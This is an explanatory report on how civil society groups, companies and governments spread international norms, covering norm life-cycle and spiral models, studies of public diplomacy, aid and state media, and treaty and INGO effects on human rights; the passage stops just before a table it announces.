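# How civil society and private actors spread norms compared with state-led diplomacy

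## What does it mean to spread a norm, and who does it?

Norms are shared expectations about how a given kind of actor ought to behave, such as that soldiers should spare medics, governments should let women vote, and companies should not hide a dangerous fault. They spread between countries in two broad ways. Governments promote them to other governments and to foreign publics through treaties, joint statements, conditions on aid, and publicity. Outside government, campaigners, scientists, professional bodies, companies that write standards, and auditors who check compliance also spread them. It is hard to say which way works better, partly because the two overlap constantly and partly because "works" can mean anything from a shift in an opinion poll to an end to torture.

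### The basic terms

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report that scholars generally agree a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" distinguishes norms from behaviour that is merely regular. Breaking a norm brings disapproval, and those who break one tend to explain themselves. When the United States gave reasons for keeping landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as evidence that a norm against mines was emerging, since otherwise the United States would have had nothing to justify. So a norm can exist while a powerful state breaks it. Calling something a norm does not imply approval, since ideas of racial superiority and divine right were once norms.

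A norm carrier is any person or organization that takes a norm to those who do not yet hold or follow it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, became one after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted the protection of the wounded and of medical staff through the first Geneva Convention. In this early case, a private person started the work and governments signed the resulting convention.

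Governments have several instruments for spreading norms. A declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal duty, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. *The Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 1999) names the two general treaties that embody the Universal Declaration's rights, which did not take effect until 1976, and the narrower Convention Against Torture, in force from 1987. Conditionality makes a benefit depend on adopting a norm, as when a bloc of states admits only countries without the death penalty. Soft power is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for the ability to get what one wants through attraction and persuasion, without force or payment. For example, a country has some soft power if its universities draw admiring foreign students.

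Public diplomacy is a government's effort to influence the public of another country directly, for instance through a radio station it funds for listeners abroad. Scholars disagree about whether the term also covers the work of non-state groups. In *Against the Current*, Yun (2022) contrasts a 1985 definition, a government's "direct communication with foreign peoples", with a 2008 definition that includes non-state groups as practitioners. In a survey of 160 articles that Yun cites, 68 took the wider view. Yun wants to limit the term to governments again. Only the narrow sense works for comparing governments with private groups, because the wide sense puts the same organisation on both sides of the comparison.

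Civil society means organised groups that are neither part of government nor run for profit. One example is Amnesty International, an international non-governmental organisation (INGO), which means it has members or work in several countries. Much of these groups' work is shaming, or publicly criticising an actor for breaking a norm in order to make it change. Shaming can also produce backlash, a reaction that strengthens support for the criticised conduct or brings reprisals. Civil society groups also name kinds of abuse. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, notes that "disappearances" had no name as a category of abuse until Amnesty gave them one.

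A private standard is a rule written by a body other than a legislature or government, such as a code for working conditions in suppliers' factories. Companies adopt it by choice or because their customers insist. A third-party auditor, independent of both the company and its customers, may check the company's claims to comply. Safety frameworks are similar to private standards. In them, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

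### Four kinds of success

A carrier can succeed in four ways:

1. Changed opinion: more people think the norm right, which a survey can pick up.
2. Public endorsement: a government, company or official says so openly, in a speech or by joining a declaration.
3. Formal adoption: the norm enters a law, a ratified treaty or a written company policy.
4. Changed behaviour: fewer prisoners suffer torture, fewer factories lock their fire exits.

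A norm that succeeds at one level may not succeed at the next, and the order of the levels can vary. For example, a government may ratify a treaty that most of its citizens have never heard of.

Other scholars describe similar stages. As Price summarizes it, Keck and Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) lists campaigners' goals as getting an issue onto the agenda, then changing what governments say, their procedures, their policies and finally their conduct. Risse and Börzel's *Human Rights* (2012) uses two stages, commitment and compliance. A state usually has to sign or ratify something to count as committed, while a firm or a rebel group need only state that it accepts a voluntary code. Companies therefore reach "commitment" more easily than states do, which matters when comparing the number of corporate pledges with the number of ratifications.

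Decoupling is formal adoption without a change in practice, the gap between the third outcome and the fourth. A government can ratify the Convention Against Torture in good faith and issue instructions to comply, yet police officers may go on beating suspects. The government commands its army directly, but in most countries communal authorities have a large say over the police, so Risse and Börzel expect the ban to take hold in the army sooner than in the police. The quantitative research they review confirms that ratification does not by itself bring compliance, and some researchers even suggested that violations worsened after ratification.

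### How norms travel

In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, a norm has a life cycle of three stages. During emergence, people with strong convictions ("norm entrepreneurs") name a problem, dramatise it and try to persuade a first group of states, nearly always through an organisation. During the cascade, the states already persuaded press the rest with diplomatic praise and censure, and sometimes with sanctions or incentives. The rest join because they want legitimacy or want to belong, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. During internalisation, the norm becomes so widely accepted that people follow it without thinking and nobody debates it.

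Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted it. They also suggest that some states matter more than others, either because the norm would fail its purpose without them or because they have unusual moral standing. Their main case is women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country adopted it without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without any domestic pressure.

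This pattern was identified in hindsight. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict where it will, and they illustrate the one-third figure with only two cases, suffrage and landmines. The norm against alcohol never tipped, even though many suffrage campaigners also campaigned for it with similar energy.

In this model, norm entrepreneurs must first persuade states, which then become the main actors spreading the norm, though private groups continue to monitor and publicise violations. Finnemore and Sikkink mention an exception in which environmental activists went straight to companies, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich containers.

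Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model applies more narrowly, to a local group whose own government will not listen. As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* recounts it, the group turns to international NGOs, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever stands in the way at home. States are therefore both the obstacle and a source of pressure, and the NGOs rely largely on the power of governments. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes the reverse pattern, in which international NGOs that meet resistance abroad start the campaign and recruit local groups to it. The two patterns can look the same from a distance, but only in the original does the demand come from the people for whom the campaign claims to speak.

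The spiral model of Risse, Ropp and Sikkink builds the boomerang into a longer sequence about repressive governments. The University of Oslo's *HR* lecture slides set out its five phases:

1. Repression: the government represses its opponents, and a network abroad gathers information and attracts attention.
2. Denial: international condemnation grows, the government rejects it, and the domestic opposition goes around the state to find foreign allies.
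3. Tactical concessions: the government makes cosmetic changes, which strengthen the opposition at home but can also end in backlash and cycles of violence.
4. Prescriptive status: the government accepts the norm as valid and ratifies treaties.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour: officials follow the norm as a matter of course.

Formal adoption belongs to the fourth phase and changed behaviour to the fifth, and the model was weakest at explaining the step between them. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), a later volume by Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, made that step its central question. The first version of the model had assumed that governments which break norms are unwilling to comply, but some are unable to because they lack officials, courts or control of their own territory. Risse and Börzel also report that in the original case studies, human rights under authoritarian governments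 improved only through regime change and democratisation, except in Morocco. Outside pressure may have helped to bring those changes about, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement it caused.

In all three models, the norm arrives more or less finished, and local actors either accept or reject it. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), objects that this treats them as pupils when they in fact choose and edit what they adopt. He describes a process he calls localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits what they already believe. They resist at first. Then some who are trusted in their own society see a use for the norm and present it as their own initiative. They graft it onto existing norms and prune what does not fit. If the process is completed, the result raises the standing of the local tradition instead of replacing it.

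Acharya's evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Towards the end of the Cold War, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders each proposed an Asian security body modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. ASEAN's governments disliked both the idea and the fact that it came from outsiders. A network of think tanks from five member countries, in discussion with Western scholars, then recast "common security" as "cooperative security", which still included all the powers and rejected deterrence but dropped the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics. In 1994 the new ASEAN Regional Forum held its first meeting, with China and the United States as members. After the financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, made a second proposal, that ASEAN loosen its rule against interference in members' internal affairs.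 The proposal led only to some weak policy instruments.

Surin was an insider, so local sponsorship was evidently not enough. Acharya attributes the difference to how well each idea could be made to fit, which is plausible, although fit is much easier to judge once the result is known. In his account, states adopt and alter the norm, and the useful go-between may be an official, a scholar or an NGO. European confidence-building came with binding duties and inspections, but the Asian version is voluntary, so whether the norm spread depends on whether the reduced version counts.

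### Why the comparison is hard

None of these models has a purely private route from campaign to changed state behaviour, and the cases also mix state and private actors. Price points out that the Soviet scientists in one celebrated study of activism against the arms race were all government employees, and that governments finance some private groups. Parker (2018), in *Civil Society or Civil Service?*, recounts how Russia, the Russian Orthodox Church and conservative groups such as the World Congress of Families campaigned together for a "Protection of the Family" resolution at the UN Human Rights Council. Researchers could reasonably classify that campaign as either state diplomacy or civil society activism.

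Measures also differ. A survey after a minister's visit records opinion, a list of ratifications records adoption, and a count of political prisoners records behaviour. If a government moves opinion by five points and an NGO gets twelve prisoners released, the two results are not directly comparable.

Selection is the most misleading problem. Carriers choose their targets, and researchers choose which campaigns to study. Price observes that case studies of activism often take on "least likely" cases, where success would be most surprising, and he sees some merit in the complaint that this literature neglects failures. Hard targets lower a carrier's success rate, while leaving out failures raises it.

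Hard targets alone can badly distort a comparison between NGOs and governments. In a hypothetical example, an NGO and a government each try to persuade 100 countries to stop a certain practice. The NGO approaches almost entirely countries that are hard to persuade, while the government approaches almost entirely easy ones.

| Kind of case (invented figures) | NGO succeeds | Government succeeds |
|---|---|---|
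| Easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All | 36 of 100 (36%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

The NGO does better than the government with both easy and hard cases, even though the government looks twice as effective in the totals. If each had faced fifty easy cases and fifty hard ones and kept its success rates, the NGO would have won 60 and the government 50. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

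A fair comparison requires sorting targets by difficulty before looking at the results. Risse and Börzel suggest some possible criteria: whether the country is a democracy, whether the state can enforce its own decisions, whether the people who make the promise also control those who must keep it, and how much the target depends on outside money and good opinion. Sorting helps only if both carriers of the norm took some cases of each kind. If the NGO had taken only hard cases, there would be no easy ones to compare with the other carrier's, and no statistical adjustment could make up for that.

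## Does public diplomacy by governments change minds abroad?

Governments can improve their image abroad. One fairly trustworthy estimate is that an official visit raises approval of the visiting leader by about two percentage points for about three weeks. It is much less clear whether public diplomacy changes what foreigners think governments, armies or companies ought to do, mainly because few researchers have studied this.

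This question is hard to answer partly because "changing minds" can mean three different things. Suppose a Norwegian prime minister tours Kenya to campaign against cluster bombs. A Kenyan who follows the news may come to like Norway more, support Norway's proposal for a treaty, or believe that no army should use cluster bombs, regardless of who is asking. Only the last of these means that a norm has spread. People can like Norway without having a view on cluster bombs, or oppose the bombs while disliking Norway.

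### Visits by leaders

The best study of visits by foreign leaders uses the Gallup World Poll, which asks people in many countries whether they approve of the job performance of the leadership of the United States, China and other major powers. Between 2008 and 2018, Gallup happened to be interviewing people in a country on 86 occasions when a leader of one of these powers visited. The visitors were 15 leaders of nine countries (Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and they went to 38 countries. The study's team of political scientists compared people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, excluding the first day of the visit. The two groups totaled 32,456 respondents.

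The timing matters because leaders choose where to go. If researchers simply compared countries that received a visit with countries that did not, they could not separate the effect of the trip from the reasons for it. But it is hard to imagine a foreign ministry planning a state visit around Gallup's calendar. Whether a particular Dane answered just before or just after Barack Obama arrived in December 2009 was close to a matter of luck, so the two groups of Danes should otherwise hold similar views. The model is simple:

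$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if respondent $i$ approves of the leader who made visit $j$, and $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the interview took place after the first day of the visit. The term $\alpha_j$ is a separate baseline for each visit, so the model compares Danes only with other Danes. The effect of a visit is $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. Any one visit might coincide with another big news story, but such coincidences are unlikely to push the results in the same direction 86 times. The before and after groups were also similar on most demographic measures, and adjusting for the four that differed barely changed the results.

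After a leader visited a foreign country, approval of that leader there rose by 2.3 percentage points. Disapproval fell by 1.4 points and the share without an opinion by 0.9, although the last change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain in approval lasted up to about 20 days. The paper describes the gain as large because it equals 41% of the amount by which foreign approval of a leader moves in an average year, about 5.5 points. This seems a little generous, since it compares a gain that fades within a month with the change over a whole year.

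Media coverage made the biggest difference. The team found no coverage of public events, such as tours or televised press conferences, for 17 of the visits, and those visits had no measurable effect. Visits with offers of aid, threats or business deals did not account for the result, and neither did visits by American presidents. The effect looked larger only when the visiting country was vastly stronger than its host, as when China's leader visited Rwanda. Leaders in their first year of office gained roughly twice as much as those who had served five years or more. The team treats these last comparisons as exploratory.

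These visits seem to work more by introducing a leader to the public than by persuading it. The effect is largest for unfamiliar leaders and disappears without cameras, and it lasts longer among people who had no opinion than among those who disapproved. The 2.3-point estimate also comes only from visits that both governments wanted, where the host usually had its own reasons to make the guest look good. A leader whose message the host government doesn't want its public to hear is in a harder position, and the estimate is a poor guide to how that visit would affect opinion.

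### Visits during the Iraq war

Goldsmith and Horiuchi, in *Spinning the Globe?*, looked at a period when American leaders had an increasingly unpopular policy to defend. They used surveys in 61 countries from September 2001 to 2006 and asked how visits by senior American officials affected views of American foreign policy. The political science site Good Authority gives their results for three periods, divided by the start of the Iraq war in 2003 and by the scandal over American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib:

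| Period | Positive answers after a visit | Negative answers after a visit |
|---|---|---|
| After 11 September 2001 | 8% more | 16% fewer |
| Iraq war to Abu Ghraib | no significant change | 17% more |
| After Abu Ghraib | 9 points fewer | 20 points more |

Goldsmith and Horiuchi argue that the effect of a visit depends on the visitor's credibility. The visit draws attention to him, which helps if people are inclined to believe him and hurts if they are not.

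That is plausible, but the study is weaker than the one built on Gallup's calendar. It compares countries that had a visit with countries that had none and adjusts for the differences the researchers could observe, but American officials may have had reasons to travel that nobody measured. If they went more often after 2003 to places where support for the war was collapsing, hostile opinion would follow their visits even if the visits didn't cause it. The effects are also several times as large as 2.3 points, which is a reason for caution even though the survey questions differ. Goldsmith and Horiuchi claim only "some evidence" of backlash. It seems reasonable to believe that the benefit shrank and to leave open whether the visits did harm.

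### State media, influencers and diplomats online

State media can be tested more cleanly, because researchers can randomly assign who watches what. The most impressive result comes from *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), in which Daniel Mattingly and five colleagues report an experiment in 19 countries. According to *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, the 6,276 participants watched one of four pairs of videos: two from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster; two from Share America, a US State Department platform; one of each; or two nature films. They then said whether they would prefer a Chinese-style or American-style political system in their own country.

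Among people who had watched nature films, 16% chose the Chinese system, compared with 54% of those who had watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points. When people saw one video from each side, support for the Chinese system rose by 6 points.

The jump from 16% to 54% is very large for two short videos, but there are reasons to discount it. According to the paper's summary, the average respondent moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. If many people started near the middle of the scale, a small shift in opinion would move many of them across it. The contrast with the American videos is also less damning than it looks, because the American system started at 84% and could gain at most 16 points. The 6-point result is probably closest to ordinary life, in which people hear from more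 than one government, though these viewers also saw half as much Chinese material. Everyone answered immediately after watching, so it is unknown how much of the change lasted.

Governments also have to get people to watch. Earlier research cited in *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) found that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it. To address this in their own experiment, the researchers built a working copy of TikTok, the short-video app, and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes each. Some participants' feeds included videos from Chinese state accounts, some included videos by influencers who praise China but have no declared tie to its government, and others contained only unrelated material. A fifth of the participants had to watch whatever came up, while the rest could scroll past.

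The influencers made people like China more, while the state accounts made people who could scroll freely like it less. People who had to watch the state videos showed a drop of about the same size, but that group was small and the drop could have been due to chance. On a four-point scale, each extra minute of influencer video raised favourability by about 0.1, and each extra minute of state video lowered it by 0.05. The most damaging state videos criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, including clips of the foreign ministry attacking American policy. The most effective influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and new infrastructure.

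State media seemed to persuade a worldwide audience and annoy an American one. A likely reason is that the Americans were hearing a foreign government insult their country. The influencers differed from state media in both who they were and what they talked about, so the experiment cannot show which difference made them do better. It does show that private individuals did a government's publicity better than the government's own outlets, apparently at little cost to the government. Incerti and colleagues estimate that a typical influencer of this kind earns $400 to $800 a month from the videos.

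Tone mattered in India too. In May 2020, researchers showed real tweets to some 2,300 Indian internet users. One group read friendly messages, mostly from China's ambassador, about topics such as donations to the Indian Red Cross. Another read attacks on the United States by "wolf warriors", the nickname for China's more combative diplomats. A third read tweets about entertainment. The friendly tweets improved opinions of China's government by about a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th, while the attacks on the United States had no effect.

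Then, in mid-June, Chinese and Indian troops fought on the border and at least 20 Indian soldiers died. Within days, the researchers repeated the experiment with a similar number of people. To their surprise, the friendly tweets still worked about as well as before. But the wolf-warrior tweets now lowered opinions of the Chinese people and raised opinions of Americans. The researchers had not planned the second round in advance, and their participants were mostly young, English-speaking and male.

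Waseda University's *Impact of China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy" on Public Opinion in East Asia* (2026) reports a test of China's combative diplomatic style on over 6,000 people in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Participants read either five neutral posts about China or five combative ones that praised China and criticised the United States. The combative posts made people like China less in all three places. In South Korea they also lowered trust in the Chinese government. They damaged the image of the United States less, and only in some contexts.

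### Aid, exchanges and cultural institutes

One might expect aid to improve a donor's image more than a tweet would, but the effect is hard to measure because donors often help countries that already like them. Political scientist Matthew Winters reviews ways around this problem in Good Authority's *Ending U.S. foreign aid hurts far more than aid programs* (2025). One is to study PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS, because it allocates money according to how common HIV is, which should have nothing to do with opinions of the United States. Where PEPFAR spending was twice as high, the ratio of people who approved of the United States to people who disapproved was 20% higher. In an evenly split country, that would mean about 55 people approving for every 45 disapproving.

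An earthquake in northern Pakistan provided another test, because how close people lived to the fault was unrelated to their political opinions. Four years later, people near the fault, who were more likely to have received foreign help, were still 30 percentage points more likely to say they trusted foreigners than people farther away. The effect was very large and lasting, but it is not clearly a success for governments, because international NGOs provided help as well as states.

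Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021), in *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, combined surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of American and Chinese aid projects. Using a method called spatial difference-in-differences, they compared people near a project that was already running with people near one that had yet to start. Both places attracted a donor, so they should be alike in most of the ways that attract donors, but only people near the running project had experienced its effects. American aid appeared to raise support for the United States. Chinese aid did not raise support for China and may have lowered it, while support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers went up.

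Winters cites another study which found that completed Chinese projects did improve opinions of the Chinese government, so the evidence on China conflicts. He also mentions research in Afghanistan that found no link between aid and attitudes to foreigners, and correlations suggesting that American aid to an undemocratic government may worsen opinions of the United States among that government's opponents. I expect that aid improves a donor's image in most places, and that the size of the effect depends a good deal on who the recipients think is getting the help.

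There is less evidence on cultural institutes and exchanges. Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that China sponsors at foreign universities, seem to increase interest in China and bring more favourable press coverage, but they do not necessarily improve opinions of its government. Comparing former exchange students with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of an exchange, because a student who applies to spend a year in Germany probably likes Germany already. The study of 86 visits lists the effect of exchange programmes, relative to visits, as a question for future research.

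### The American cuts of 2025

In 2025 the United States stopped using several of these tools at once. It had been the largest funder of efforts to spread democracy abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), closed the State Department's human rights bureau, and cut off funding to the National Endowment for Democracy, which passed public money to other organisations. It also moved to close the agency that runs American foreign broadcasting. American aid payments fell from $72 billion in fiscal 2024 to $47 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid*.

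If aid creates goodwill, cutting it should reduce that goodwill. *Global Public Opinion on US Leadership in 2025* (Goldsmith, 2026) used Gallup data from more than 100 countries and found "some evidence" that the aid cuts contributed to a fall in approval of American leadership. The damage in 2025 was substantial but only slightly worse than during Trump's first term or George W. Bush's presidency, when USAID remained open. Many other American policies also changed in 2025, so the effect of the cuts is difficult to isolate. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 16 countries, a year after USAID closed, many people could not say how the end of most American humanitarian aid would affect their own country, and many others expected the effect to be negative.

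The evidence on the effects of cuts to broadcasting is mostly testimony. Radio Free Asia, which the American government funded to reach listeners in China and elsewhere, lost most of its funding. Semafor's *Who lost (the information war with) China?* suggests that its influence in much of China may have been modest, because people in the big coastal cities could already pick up better-made Western television from Hong Kong. Its Tibetan and Uyghur services mattered more, as a link to those communities and as an irritant to the Communist Party. A state-run Chinese newspaper celebrated the end of a "lie factory", which is evidence of hostility to the station in Beijing but gives little indication of how many minds it had changed.

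Semafor also quotes Li Qiang, whose group China Labor Watch had its funding frozen in February and later restored. He thinks the harm to American influence may take a year or more to show. His group is another example of state and private work overlapping, since a cut to state diplomacy also took money from an NGO.

### From liking a country to backing its policies

Winters and his colleagues tested whether goodwill turns into support, as diplomats often assume, by telling some people in Bangladesh that the United States paid for a well-known national network of health clinics. This improved their opinion of the United States but did not make them significantly more willing to take its side on policy.

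The friendly Chinese tweets raised Indians' support for cooperating with China, although the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers calculated their index separately for each round. In the TikTok experiment, both the influencers and the state accounts made Americans somewhat more supportive of trade and security cooperation with China. The state accounts' effect is odd because they had also made people like China less. Incerti and colleagues warn that the increase in support does not hold under their strictest statistical corrections.

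Bad news about a country may have a stronger effect on policy opinions than good publicity does. In *Democratic Backsliding Damages Foreign Public Support for Security Cooperation*, Inouye, Horiuchi and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 6,000 people in the countries that share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance. Information that a partner's democracy was deteriorating consistently reduced support for sharing intelligence with it. Goldsmith found only limited evidence in Gallup data for 2025 that the fall in America's image has made foreign publics less willing to cooperate. Both findings can be right, because a survey experiment shows people news they might otherwise have missed or forgotten.

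Public support then has to influence the government. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* uses surveys from 58 countries to examine whether publics' views of American foreign policy affected what their governments did for the United States in 2003. According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Global Public Opinion, US Foreign Policy and Public Diplomacy*, the two researchers hold that soft power influences international relations, but only when the sender is credible and the issue is one people care about. A University of Chicago thesis, *Did USAID Aid the US?* (2026), criticises the whole literature for relying on polls and neglecting political elites, who have to turn goodwill into policy. I think that criticism is fair, because a norm carrier who wants a treaty needs ministers to sign it, and a two-point rise in a leader's approval gives them little reason to do so.

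### Which studies measure a norm?

The table sorts the main results by outcome. A dash marks an outcome for which there is no reported result.

| Tool | Liking the sender | Agreeing with its policy | Adopting its norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' visits, 2008–2018 | up 2.3 points for about 20 days | – | – |
| American visits, 2001–2006 | – | up at first, later down | – |
| Friendly Chinese tweets in India | slightly up | up, but fragile | – |
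| Combative Chinese posts in East Asia | down | – | no change in democratic values |
| Chinese state videos in 19 countries | – | – | more people prefer China's political system |
| Pro-China influencers on TikTok | up | up, tentatively | better view of China's political system; no change in petition signing |
| American aid in Africa | up | – | stronger belief in elections |
| News of American-funded clinics in Bangladesh | up | no clear change | – |

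The results in the last column all concern democracy or its rivals. None concerns a specific rule of conduct, such as a ban on a weapon or a duty to report accidents. This limits their relevance, because most campaigns for norms promote specific rules.

The African study is the clearest case of a norm gaining support. Blair and colleagues found that American aid appeared to strengthen recipients' commitment to liberal democratic values, including the belief that elections matter, and that Chinese aid did not weaken that commitment and may have strengthened it. If Chinese aid did strengthen it, the American effect is hard to attribute to American persuasion, since China was presumably not promoting competitive elections. Perhaps a working clinic or road makes people more attached to democratic government regardless of who paid for it. The Chinese result is tentative, though, and American aid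 may work differently.

The 19-country experiment also measured which system people would want at home, which is close to a norm. But SCCEI's account of why people changed their views suggests that their standards changed less than their beliefs about the facts. The videos convinced viewers that China's government was responsive and delivered growth, but did little to convince them that China was democratic. Someone who has always thought that governments should deliver growth, and now believes that China's does so better, has changed their beliefs about China, rightly or wrongly, without adopting a new norm.

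In East Asia, by contrast, the posts openly attacked democracy, and support for democratic values did not change. Participants saw only five posts, and people who grew up voting may be especially hard to persuade. The TikTok experiment also included a test closer to behaviour, an invitation to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen crackdown and condemned the Chinese government. Neither the influencers nor the state accounts changed how many people clicked to sign, even though both had changed how people felt about China.

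A government may also spread norms through its own conduct, without sending any message. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding and the Decline of Democratic Support Abroad* presents a theory that information about democratic decline in one country can increase support for authoritarian government in another. If that is right, a democracy that neglects its own institutions could undo what its aid and broadcasting had achieved abroad.

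## Do state commitments or civil society groups do more to change behaviour?

Signing a human rights treaty probably does little by itself to stop a government from torturing people. Countries with more ties to international NGOs treat their citizens somewhat better, though it is unclear how much the NGOs contributed to this. Governments have been more successful at changing other governments' laws when they offered something valuable in return, such as membership of the European Union. States and private groups also depend on each other, and some well-known successes of civil society began with a promise that a government had little intention of keeping.

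### The record of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to gather every statistical evaluation of treaties between more than two countries. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, describes ten years of work in which the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and ended up with 224 studies. Only 82 of these reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. The team analysed 53 treaties in all, according to an interview with one of its members, Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

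*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters wanted, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. It was associated with poorer human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which is not about children, was associated with less child labour.

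The evidence is too weak to conclude that the Convention on the Rights of the Child increased child labour. Nearly every country has ratified it, so researchers have very few non-members for comparison and must rely largely on comparing each country before and after ratification. Any other change over the same years, such as in how strictly monitors judged governments, could then look like an effect of the treaty.

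The review is better at showing whether treaties have any effect than how large that effect is. To combine studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture, it converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A large Z-statistic can come from a large effect or from a small effect in a big dataset. The review also covers only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

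Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for human rights treaties, which mostly rely on committees that receive reports and complaints but cannot punish anyone.

But trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, so the threat of formal punishment can't fully explain their success. They probably also work because each side wants what the other has promised. If Brazil breaks a deal by raising its tariffs, its partners can respond by raising theirs, whereas other governments can't usefully respond to police torture in Brazil by torturing their own suspects.

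Oversight may still do some good. The UN Human Rights Council reviews governments' human rights records in turn. It set the schedule by lottery, so the timing of a country's review does not depend on its conduct. Research based on this lottery finds that monitoring makes governments more likely to release political prisoners and prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to create truth commissions. Governments may be choosing visible improvements and avoiding steps that could expose them to more criticism later.

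Hoffman's team also found larger effects when researchers evaluated a treaty at signing rather than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that treaties work mainly by socialising officials, who absorb a norm while they negotiate over it. Poirier told Nautilus that negotiations attract news coverage and often involve civil society. If he is right, campaigners caused some of the effect that Hoffman's team attributed to treaties.

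But governments may also sign treaties when they have already begun to change. A country that is abolishing a practice has good reason to sign a ban on it, and its behaviour would then improve around the time of signing even if the treaty had no effect. The same problem affects the finding that treaties negotiated among a few countries do better than those negotiated among hundreds. Countries in small groups may be better at holding each other to their promises, or they may have agreed from the start.

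### Treaties and INGOs in one model

Unlike Hoffman's team, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) compared treaties with NGOs, putting both into one statistical model in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*. They argue that governments ratify human rights treaties because doing so demands little of them and makes them look respectable. Nobody can force them to comply, and having ratified may even protect them from further pressure. Guatemala, for example, ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six main ones by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

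They also argue that every ratification makes human rights harder for governments to dismiss as a foreign idea, and that INGOs exploit this when they publicise abuses. They call this the "paradox of empty promises". They therefore predicted that ratifying treaties would make no difference to how governments behaved or be associated with worse behaviour, while ties to INGOs would be associated with better behaviour.

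Their data cover 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. Each country has a yearly score from 1 (terror against the whole population) to 5 (political imprisonment and torture are rare). The scores come mainly from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. The researchers counted how many of the six treaties a country had ratified and how many INGOs had members there. The number of INGOs averaged 495 and ranged from 0 to 3,127. They also controlled for income, trade, democracy, population and the country's score in the previous year.

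A score of 4 is better than a score of 2 but not twice as good, so Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used a method called ordered probit. It assumes that each country has some underlying level of respect for human rights, and that the five scores divide this level into bands. Their main model, based on 2,058 country-years (one country observed for one year), is roughly:

$$R_{it} = 1.46\,S_{i,t-1} - 0.069\,T_{it} + 0.0003\,N_{it} + \text{other factors} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

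Here $R_{it}$ is the underlying respect for rights in country $i$ in year $t$, $S_{i,t-1}$ is the country's score the year before, $T_{it}$ is the number of treaties it has ratified, and $N_{it}$ is its number of INGO memberships. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation the model does not explain. It has a standard deviation of 1, which sets the unit of the scale.

In the model, ratifying all six treaties contributes 6 × −0.069, or about −0.41, while 1,000 INGO memberships contribute 1,000 × 0.0003, or +0.30. A country would therefore need 1,380 memberships, nearly three times the average, to offset six treaties. Past conduct has a much larger effect, with one extra point on the previous year's score adding 1.46.

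The figure for INGOs is very rough. The published coefficient of 0.0003 could be rounded from anything between 0.00025 and 0.00035, so the estimate for 1,000 memberships could be between 0.25 and 0.35, and offsetting six treaties could take between about 1,200 and 1,700 memberships. The statistical uncertainty is larger, since the published standard error implies that the estimate for 1,000 memberships could plausibly be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5.

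Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also used the model to calculate probabilities. The table gives the chance that an otherwise average country has a score of 3, which they call widespread repression. "Many memberships" means more memberships than three-quarters of the observations had.

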